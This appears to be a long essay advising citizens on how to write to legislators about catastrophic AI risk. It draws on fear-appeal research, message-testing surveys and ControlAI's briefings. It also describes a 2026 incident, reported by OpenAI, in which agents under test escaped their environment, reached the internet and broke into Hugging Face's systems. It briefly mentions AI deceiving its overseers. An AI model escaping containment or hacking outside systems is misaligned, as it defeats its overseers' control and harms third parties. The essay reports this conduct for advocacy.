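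*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 short messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12% according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). But the same messages lowered support for climate policy among sceptics, and people who saw them did less of a task that funded tree planting. Making climate change feel closer increased belief the most, and writing a letter for a child to read in the future increased policy support the most. Most of these effects were small, but a campaign that only counted shares would have chosen the gloomy message and lost some support for its policies.

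### How fear leads to action or avoidance

In psychology, a "fear appeal" is a message that tries to frighten people into following its advice. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of warnings about alcohol, describes one of the most widely used theories of how such messages work, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge whether they can do what the message recommends and whether it would help. Those who are confident about both usually try to deal with the danger. Those who are frightened but see no useful response tend to deal with the fear instead, by rejecting the message or avoiding the subject.

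No threat is more severe than extinction, so a letter about it hardly needs more frightening detail. It is much more likely to lack a suggestion for what the legislator can do. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian added that they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. García Martínez now mentions possible actions much sooner. She published her earlier account of ControlAI's briefings under the name leticiagarcia.

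*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. People who saw a fear appeal moved in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations more than the comparison groups on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This means the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61% of people who did not. The effect was modest, but the researchers found very few circumstances in which it disappeared and none in which fear appeals backfired.

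They also tested several predictions about when frightening messages fail. Messages worked better if they assured people that they could act, or that acting would help. Messages without this assurance had a weaker effect but did not make things worse. Highly frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. Fear appeals worked better for one-off actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for habits such as exercise. Signing a statement or asking a question in committee is also a one-off action, so this result is mildly encouraging for citizens who ask a legislator to do either.

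*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises a dispute in which critics argue that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. An earlier meta-analysis, which Tannenbaum and colleagues cite, found negative effects. It is also somewhat uncertain whether fear caused the results, because only 71 of the 248 studies measured how frightened people were.

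There is less evidence about what people do than about their attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals affected attitudes and information processing more than intentions. Only one study recorded whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal, and uptake was the same.

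It is also harder to show a legislator than a patient that the recommended action will work. Someone who reads a warning about tetanus can get vaccinated that afternoon and be much safer, but an MP who responds to a warning about superintelligence by signing a statement leaves the danger almost unchanged. A constituent can still truthfully say that the MP is able to do what they are asking.

### Whether dire warnings reduce belief

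People who advise against apocalyptic language often cite an experiment on climate change. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) starts from the observation that many people believe the world is basically just and orderly. A forecast in which innocent people suffer on a huge scale conflicts with that belief. People can protect the belief by deciding that the forecast is wrong, which also makes them less willing to act on it.

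The first experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* used a "just world scale" to measure how strongly 97 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, believed in a just world. Among students with a strong belief, dire messages that offered no solution increased scepticism about climate change, while dire messages that presented the problem as solvable reduced it. Students with a weak belief did not show this pattern.

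The second experiment tried to change the belief itself. Feinberg and Willer had 45 people in 15 American cities unscramble sentences, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Half were given sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" and the rest sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". All then answered questions about climate change. The researchers concluded that both experiments supported their explanation.

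The 2011 paper is weak evidence that talk of catastrophe backfires, because its studies had only 142 participants in total. The second study had about 22 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. Feinberg and Willer later joined two colleagues in planning replications with 6,860 participants. In their plan, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they describe the original studies as underpowered and say that public opinion on climate change has shifted since.

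The much larger study in 63 countries gives the theory some indirect support, since its gloomy message reduced support for climate policy among people who were already sceptical, though it did not have that effect on everybody. Dire warnings may therefore do most harm with the people campaigners most want to persuade, and a citizen has more reason to be careful with a sceptical legislator than with a worried one.

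Later climate experiments mostly suggest that stronger emotion does not lead to more action. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), people read letters a language model had written in the voice of someone living in the future. The letters stirred stronger feelings without making readers do more about climate change, and a letter from the reader's own future child did no better than one from a stranger. Many people who write to legislators about AI mention their children, but this may add less force than they expect.

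*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), by a team that included Feinberg and Willer, tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans to see which would increase public, political and financial support for climate action. The Stanford Daily reported that the positive messages drove collective action (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026).

Quoting experts has limits too. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, some of the 10,527 participants were told that scientists agree human-caused climate change is real. This corrected their idea of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations, but barely changed their own beliefs (by 0.1 at most) or their worry (0.05). It had no direct effect on their support for public action. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.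 AI researchers have no comparable consensus about extinction, so a citizen who quotes the 2023 statement can expect at best to correct a legislator's impression that only fringe figures are worried.

### What warnings about AI do to the public's beliefs

On average, people who read or hear a warning about AI catastrophe become somewhat more worried about AI, although many do not change their views. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, five headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. Participants in two studies from 2026 received far more than headlines.

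Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that their method could detect a change of opinion at all, they also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One extract warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". They compared opinions before and after reading among the 97 people who passed a reading test.

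After reading a packet about catastrophe, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The researchers reported the evidence for each change as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the answers are if views changed than if they did not. It was over 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the danger that worries most campaigners.

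The study had no comparison group that read something else. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after the reading, which could explain some of the change, or lack of it. The result for the question about society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

The loss of confidence in safety testing could undermine a citizen's request for independent testing. Fear appeal theory holds that people act on a threat when they think the recommended response will work. If a warning convinces a legislator that nobody can test these systems properly, the legislator may conclude that a testing law is pointless. The citizen should therefore explain what a test can detect and admit what it would miss.

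*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard University study, tested the effect of a live conversation on people's views. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and 13 minutes taking audience questions. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after, in which they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded.

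Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table shows the Harvard results by how much people said they already knew about the subject. The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
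| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

Newcomers to the subject changed their views most, which is encouraging because most legislators are newcomers too. But these newcomers had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and beforehand they rated the risk about as high as the other attendees did. A legislator who agrees to a meeting out of politeness may react differently. The fall among experts means little because it comes from two people.

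The event had no control group, and Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unimpressed. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, but the survey did not measure whether anyone acted on that view.

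### Which AI messages make people want to act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

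Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently across different wordings. Existential risk came last overall. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

This method ranks messages well but doesn't show how many people each one persuades. Even the lowest-ranked message could persuade many people. Nobody in the survey signed a petition or phoned an office, so it also can't show whether a message leads people to act. With only three messages per theme, one poor message can lower a theme's score. In the mental health theme, a line about AI being "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt reality did so poorly that it significantly lowered the average. Three different sentences about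 extinction might have scored better.

Popular messages don't necessarily lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain, so a message about job losses may lead them to sign up for a course rather than write to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They are advocates, but they take existential risk seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. Their advice to talk about something other than extinction is therefore more interesting than the same advice from people who dismiss the risk.

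Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why the theme does badly: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these explains reactions to AI. The first reason looks doubtful. It relies on terror management theory, but none of that theory's three predictions about messages that mention death held up in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, which included 89 studies of such messages. Those predictions were narrower than the claim that people tune out when they hear about death, but their failure leaves that claim with little support.

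The third reason is more convincing. It fits the finding that climate change became more believable when it felt closer. It may also explain why warnings about nuclear war worked and warnings about AI have not. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected public opinion and policy. As Trippenbach and colleagues point out, nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and many millions of people had lived through the devastation of the Second World War. Most people have experienced nothing like an AI system escaping human control.

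That changed slightly in the summer of 2026, while the research firm Engagious was testing messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. The first round, on 28 and 29 July, used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the case for catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

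Before the second round on 13 and 20 August, more details emerged about the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people stopped seeing warnings of future catastrophe as implausible fearmongering.

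The incident also reminded participants of films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Critics often use such comparisons to dismiss the warning, but these participants were taking it more seriously. They may have been prompted by the second script, which acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. The comparison seems to do less damage when it accompanies a real event, though Engagious did not test this separately.

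Focus groups are weaker evidence than experiments, and Engagious does not say how many people took part. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing". The incident was also in the news. But the result agrees with common sense and with staffers' complaint that they judge AI by what they have seen it do.

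The policy results from these groups may matter more to a citizen than the results on belief, because people apparently did not have to be persuaded that AI might end humanity before they would support measures that could reduce the risk. In the first round, people supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The measures Engagious lists include government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Some liberals doubted that the rules would be enforced, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

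### How British legislators reacted to the word

These AI studies all concern the public. The main evidence about legislators comes from ControlAI, whose campaign statement mentions "the risk of extinction from AI" in its first sentence. García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI showed the text to a number of staffers and MPs, they all said much the same thing: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She sometimes thought they were right, but by February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

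The prediction came from people who knew Parliament well, but it was wrong. One reason, García Martínez suggests, is that the first signatures were the hardest to get, since early supporters risked looking foolish. After about ten had signed, the number grew steadily, and after 40 or 50 it grew faster, because supporters introduced their colleagues and more constituents were writing in. The staffers may have been judging how it would feel to sign first, which few of the signatories had to do.

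The signatures show that politicians will support a statement that mentions extinction, which staffers and MPs had claimed was impossible. But nobody knows whether the word helped, because ControlAI never offered a version without it. A statement about "serious risks" might have been signed by 100 parliamentarians or by 300. The rest of the statement was also mild, which made it easier to sign.

A briefing also gives an MP much more explanation than a survey gives its respondents. García Martínez has held over 150 meetings with parliamentarians and their teams, usually with a colleague, and says she changes her examples to suit the person. Many parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist being shut down. Trippenbach and colleagues' respondents saw about a sentence on extinction, alongside three other messages, and couldn't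 ask what it meant. That may explain the different reactions as much as the difference between politicians and the public does. The Harvard audience, who heard about extinction for an hour and could ask questions, also became more worried on average.

García Martínez advises that careful speech earns more trust than confident speech. Lobbyists constantly try to impress politicians, so a visitor stands out by saying how certain they are and admitting when something is outside their expertise. She is describing her own campaign, and ControlAI has not measured this effect. But the conservatives in Engagious' first round also seemed unimpressed by powerful messengers, which at least suggests that a messenger's fame is a poor substitute for a reason to believe the warning.

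### Leading with extinction or with nearer harms

The two sides disagree partly because they want to persuade different people. Trippenbach and colleagues want to recruit large numbers of people who have never contacted a politician, while ControlAI wants to persuade the politicians. Both could be right, and a citizen might sensibly talk to neighbours about children and chatbots, then to their MP about superintelligence. But a letter to an MP has features of both situations, because a junior staffer in the MP's office may give it no more time than a survey respondent gives a message.

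One argument for leading with nearer harms is that that staffer has probably seen chatbots give bad advice but has never seen an AI system threaten humanity. The citizen can point to things that have happened, and the legislator can act on them without first settling a scientific dispute. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that laws passed in response to nearer harms can later be used against larger ones. If a teenager's suicide leads Parliament to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, the same rules and inspectors could deal with more dangerous systems. They compare this with environmentalism, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political cause.

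The same paper describes how this could fail. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to age limits and parental controls, after which the public would lose interest and nobody would be safer from loss of control over AI. Opponents might also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that there will be a wider benefit only if advocates deliberately connect each harm to broader reform, which is hard to do without explaining the broader danger.

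People who lead with extinction avoid that problem, because a legislator who understands the full danger can tell whether a proposed law would reduce it. One who has only heard about chatbots and children will reasonably think that age limits are a success. Some requests also make sense only if extinction is a risk, since nobody would negotiate a worldwide ban on superintelligence to protect entry-level jobs. Other campaigns already write to legislators about jobs, children and deepfakes, so a constituent who writes about extinction may be the only one to raise it that month. García Martínez adds that politicians find it easier to speak once they know that colleagues share their concern, and they can't learn this if everyone avoids the word "extinction".

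The drawback is that readers meet an unfamiliar and frightening claim before they have any reason to trust the person making it. Sceptical readers may stop reading. The climate results suggest that they can also become less supportive, although nobody has shown this for AI.

Hiding the main concern is also dishonest. Someone who worries most about extinction but writes only about chatbots, because that message tests better, is misleading the legislator about why they are writing. García Martínez regards honesty as an obligation, and adds that because legislators talk to one another, a campaign that gives each party different reasons will eventually lose the trust of both. She writes, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." Staffers already suspect that organised campaigns use constituents. Trippenbach and colleagues have published their strategy, and staffers who read it could start to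 wonder whether every letter about children and AI is really about something else.

Speakers can honestly choose which concerns to raise first. Most people who fear extinction also care about their children and their jobs, and they can say so truthfully. Engagious recommends starting with present harms, moving to the Hugging Face incident, then saying openly that AI by itself could threaten humanity, and finishing with specific rules. A listener who hears all of this knows what the speaker is worried about. If the speaker left out the threat to humanity, the listener would not know the full concern, even if every remaining sentence were true.

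The evidence on the public best supports this order for a constituent writing to an undecided legislator, and nothing in ControlAI's experience counts against it. A short letter can follow it in a few sentences, as long as the extinction risk appears near the top, where a hurried staffer will see it. There is much less reason to start with chatbots when the legislator has already signed a statement or spoken about superintelligence, because that legislator has accepted the premise and will probably want to know what to do next.

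## How a non-expert can make the case

A constituent who writes about catastrophic AI risk usually makes two kinds of claim, some about what they want and some about AI itself. A teacher who writes "I don't want companies to gamble with my pupils' lives" is the best authority on what that teacher wants. If the same teacher writes "Nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI", the staffer reading the letter will reasonably wonder how a teacher would know. The letter becomes more credible if the teacher attributes claims like that one to someone better informed.

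### What a constituent can say first-hand

Constituents can speak with authority about their values, their work, what their town stands to lose and what they want the legislator to do. They don't need a computer science degree to say that a company should not expose people to serious danger without their consent. A nurse who describes the week a cyberattack shut down her hospital's records tells the legislator something true about the district that a lobbyist could not, although her story does not show that AI could cause extinction.

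Some people's jobs also help them compare AI with other dangerous technologies. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its maximum expected load, drug companies have to complete several phases of trials, and regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. leticiagarcia uses these examples to argue that AI developers should have to show that their systems are safe too. A legislator who disagrees has to say either that these standards are too strict or that AI is not comparable to these technologies.

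The better reply to the comparison with bridges is that engineers know what load a bridge must bear, while nobody has agreed on a test that would prove a superintelligence safe. A constituent can accept this, since the lack of such a test is not reassuring. A pharmacist or a civil engineer may make the comparison more convincingly than an AI campaigner, because they work under safety rules themselves. But leticiagarcia warns that the conversation can drift into bridges and use up the meeting.

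A constituent who says "everyone here is worried" is making a claim about public opinion and needs a poll to support it. In a British poll that ControlAI conducted with YouGov, 79% of people supported creating a UK regulator for AI and 87% supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. Anyone quoting these figures should say that they are national and come from a campaign group's poll.

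A constituent also needs a source for claims about how AI works, what it has done and how likely a catastrophe is. In a letter or conversation, "according to OpenAI" or "in a 2023 survey of AI researchers" is enough, as long as the constituent can provide the source if a staffer asks.

### Quoting the warning instead of asserting it

leticiagarcia, who briefs British politicians for a living, writes that if a visitor says, "AI poses an extinction risk," the politician will probably ask, "How so?", and the visitor will then have to prove a disputed scientific claim. She says that even she lacks the authority to make this case convincingly on her own.

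The other approach is to say that in 2023 Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, and hand over the list of signatories. leticiagarcia briefly explains who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, points out the company leaders, and waits while the politician reads. Some are visibly surprised, and one or two remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She tells them that she was surprised too and wondered what was worrying the people who build this technology. That leads into an explanation of how developers train AI.

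Quoting the signatories shifts the burden of proof. The constituent is claiming only that certain people gave a warning, and a staffer can check in a minute that Hinton signed it. The constituent does not have to show that extinction is possible before the conversation can continue, and anyone who wants to dismiss the warning has to explain why Hinton and Bengio are wrong.

The experts who have signed a statement warning of extinction from AI may be wrong, and plenty of other experts think they are. A constituent can cite their signatures as evidence that the subject deserves a hearing, but not as proof that the danger is real. A constituent who argues that extinction must be likely because Nobel Prize winners signed takes on the burden of proving it.

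About one in three of the lawmakers leticiagarcia had briefed by May 2025 agreed to support ControlAI's campaign. She did not test the bare assertion on a comparable group, so her preference rests on her experience and the logic of the argument.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that some people react badly to the 2023 statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI's campaign statement leaves the comparison out. A constituent can fairly do the same in a short letter, as long as the letter says the signatories called AI risk "a" global priority rather than the most important one.

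### Opponents can quote experts too

Experts' estimates of the risk run from almost zero to 99.9%, so anyone can find a distinguished scientist who agrees with them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned. This is not a strong reason for a constituent to discount the sceptics, because people who are already worried are more likely to study safety.

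The larger 2023 survey of AI researchers did not show the same pattern. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. A constituent should therefore not tell a legislator that sceptical experts haven't thought about the subject.

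A survey is harder to cherry-pick than an individual expert, but the two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to point in opposite directions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and argued that a few powerful voices dominate public debate. The team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not".

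Both surveys can be right, because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a similar spread of concerns among 272 experts, who chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists, followed by the centralisation of power on 23.5%. A constituent can say that the typical researcher in the 2023 survey considered extinction possible, but not that AI researchers fear it most.

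A well-briefed staffer may also know the criticisms of the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts contacted roughly 20,000 researchers, and only 15% responded. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about extinction would not be especially likely to reply. AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents different versions of the extinction question, so only 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the version that people usually quote. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%.

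AI Impacts points out that the rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. It has an obvious interest in defending its own survey, but it does not oversell the results. It advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates, and says they matter mainly because they disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. A constituent who quotes the survey needs it only to disprove that belief.

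Company leaders are the riskiest people to quote. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people saw the statement, made weeks before a stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a blunder or fear marketing. Hubinger knows the subject far better than most people, but a sceptical staffer will think of the flotation first. In Engagious's July focus groups, warnings from company leaders did not convince conservatives.

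A constituent can cite Geoffrey Hinton before Sam Altman, since Hinton left Google partly to speak freely about AI's risks. British constituents can also quote Peter Kyle, who as technology secretary told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided "at all costs". A Labour MP would find it hard to dismiss a Labour minister's warning as an AI company's marketing.

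### Whether a story works as well as expertise

Many people without a technical background assume that a legislator's office will ignore them unless they supply technical information. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested a similar assumption in a field experiment, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting them to a webinar for legislators.

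Schiff and Schiff wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails contained only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Compared with the control emails, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%, which they treat as a tie.

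"Engagement" here means someone in the office clicked a link, signed up for the webinar, or attended it. The experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed their mind or did anything about AI. The percentages are increases relative to the control email. If 100 out of 1,000 offices had engaged with that email, 134 would have engaged with a story and 128 with expert information.

The emails in Schiff and Schiff's experiment came from a think tank, not from constituents, and none of the stories was about extinction. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT appeared, when legislators were less familiar with AI. Schiff and Schiff report that offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to engage, so offices that know more about AI may respond less. Still, the experiment suggests that a story is no worse than a fact sheet at getting an office to look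 at an email about AI.

However, experimental work by Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A story can hold a reader's attention and still lead to the wrong conclusion. Williams's arrest, for example, is a good reason to regulate facial recognition, but it may not make a legislator think about loss of control. A constituent should choose a story that illustrates the danger the letter is about.

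Local statistics may also help less than advocates expect. For *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment. In the first round, offices opened 22.8% of the emails with figures for the legislator's own state and the cost to its public services, 18.5% of those with national figures, and only 14.8% of those with state figures but no costs. The economic evidence increased opening among Democrats but not Republicans, although Republican legislators had been especially likely to say in an earlier survey that such evidence mattered to them.

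Including state data in the email did not lead more offices to click on the policy brief or ask to consult a researcher. Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each kind of email, and the differences were no longer statistically significant in models that accounted for this grouping. A constituent therefore has little reason to search for a state statistic about AI. Describing something they have seen themselves takes less time and is more likely to be new to the office.

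### Using the Hugging Face incident accurately

Constituents can point to a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment with limited internet access. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the models found a way onto the open internet "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as OpenAI put it, and then broke into Hugging Face for help with the task.

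OpenAI published a technical report in August and called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot". *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises the report. The agents coordinated with one another without human direction. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and informed the public on 21 July.

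Both OpenAI and the victim, Hugging Face, have described the attack. Before OpenAI told it who was responsible, Hugging Face had reported the attack publicly and concluded that an autonomous AI agent system carried it out from start to finish. OpenAI might benefit from making its models seem powerful, but an incident that the victim also describes is much harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's forecast.

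A constituent should mention the facts that make the incident less alarming, because a staffer who looks it up will find them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test of their hacking ability, so it is not very surprising that they hacked something. OpenAI also said the incident did not affect its own customers' data and that the test conditions differed from those of its public products. The troubling part is that the agents attacked a company outside the test and OpenAI did not notice for about a week.

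The word "rogue", which many headlines used, is best avoided because it suggests that the agents rebelled or wanted to escape. By OpenAI's account, they were trying to finish the task they had been given, which is closer to what worries researchers. The agents needed internet access and outside help to reach their goal, so they took both, a small example of the instrumental convergence that Bourgon described to senators in 2023.

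In 2025 leticiagarcia advised against opening with scenarios such as AI "escaping containment", because they seem abrupt to a listener who does not yet know how AI works. An agent has since escaped from a test, so a constituent can now mention such an escape as news. Legislators themselves were doing so within days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a bill letting federal officials shut down dangerous models. Senator Mark Warner had called for government testing before the incident became public, and he then cited the incident as a reason to go ahead.

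The example will get old, so constituents should look for a more recent one before they write. leticiagarcia brings recent newspaper articles to her meetings, and politicians often ask to keep them.

### Uncertainty, definitions and "I don't know"

People in AI companies often state the risk as a probability, which can mislead outsiders. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may mean only that the technology is unprecedented and the outcome very uncertain. Other people hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had said the company's next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The article also quotes a blunter description of such numbers as a "gut feeling".

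A constituent can leave numbers out. If they use one, they should call it an informed guess and say whose estimate it is and exactly what it covers, because details that seem minor can change what the number means.

| Overstated version | What the source supports |
|---|---|
| "Scientists say there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe us out" | 5% was the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
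| "The head of Anthropic puts the risk of extinction at 25%" | Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" |
| "A member of OpenAI's board says we will lose control of AI" | Paul Christiano expects this if companies build superintelligence without more robust ways to align it |
| "Today's AI could take over at any moment" | The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems are not capable of this |

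Defining terms is just as important. According to Reuters, Lieu and Moran's bill uses the term "loss-of-control scenario" to mean that an AI model does something risky that its developer did not intend. The Hugging Face incident could fit that definition. Many campaigners use "loss of control" to mean something far worse, that humanity can no longer correct or stop AI at all. If a constituent uses the phrase without explaining it, a staffer may think they mean the problem the bill already covers. "People permanently losing the ability to stop an AI system" is longer but much clearer.

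leticiagarcia warns that terms like "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" also confuse politicians, and recommends describing the thing itself. She often has to start further back than she expects. When politicians assume that engineers program everything an AI system does, she tells them that "AI is grown, not built." A legislator can repeat that sentence to a colleague, which matters because supporters have to explain their position in their own words.

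A commenter on her post passed on similar advice from civil servants, who recommended explaining things to politicians as if to a 12-year-old and making one key point, or two at most. This suits constituents, who have fewer facts to get wrong if they make fewer points.

A staffer will eventually ask a question the constituent can't answer. García Martínez suggests saying "this isn't my area of expertise, so take it with a pinch of salt". She also expects people who claim expertise in a subject to know its details. A constituent doesn't claim expertise in AI, but should still know what they are asking for and be able to explain why it matters to them.

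The hard question a staffer is most likely to ask is how AI would actually kill everyone. The constituent can admit that they don't know, and say that researchers have described several possibilities, including engineered diseases and AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them. If the constituent instead tells a detailed story about a virus or a hacked power grid, the staffer can find flaws in it, and the constituent will end up defending biology they don't understand. If the staffer wants more detail, the constituent can offer to send a source, which also gives them a reason to write again.

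Someone who says from the start that they are relying on Hinton, a survey and OpenAI's own report loses very little by admitting that they can't explain how a neural network works. People sometimes worry that such an admission will ruin their case, as it would if the case depended on their own technical knowledge.

### Rewriting "AI will kill us all"

The sentence "AI will kill us all" states as a fact something that nobody can know, and it gives the reader no way to check it. A constituent who feels this strongly could write three sentences instead:

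> I am worried that companies could build AI systems that people cannot control, and that this could lead to human extinction. In 2023, leading AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though some experts think extinction is very unlikely. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The incident showed that a leading developer can fail to contain its own AI, though it was not a catastrophe.

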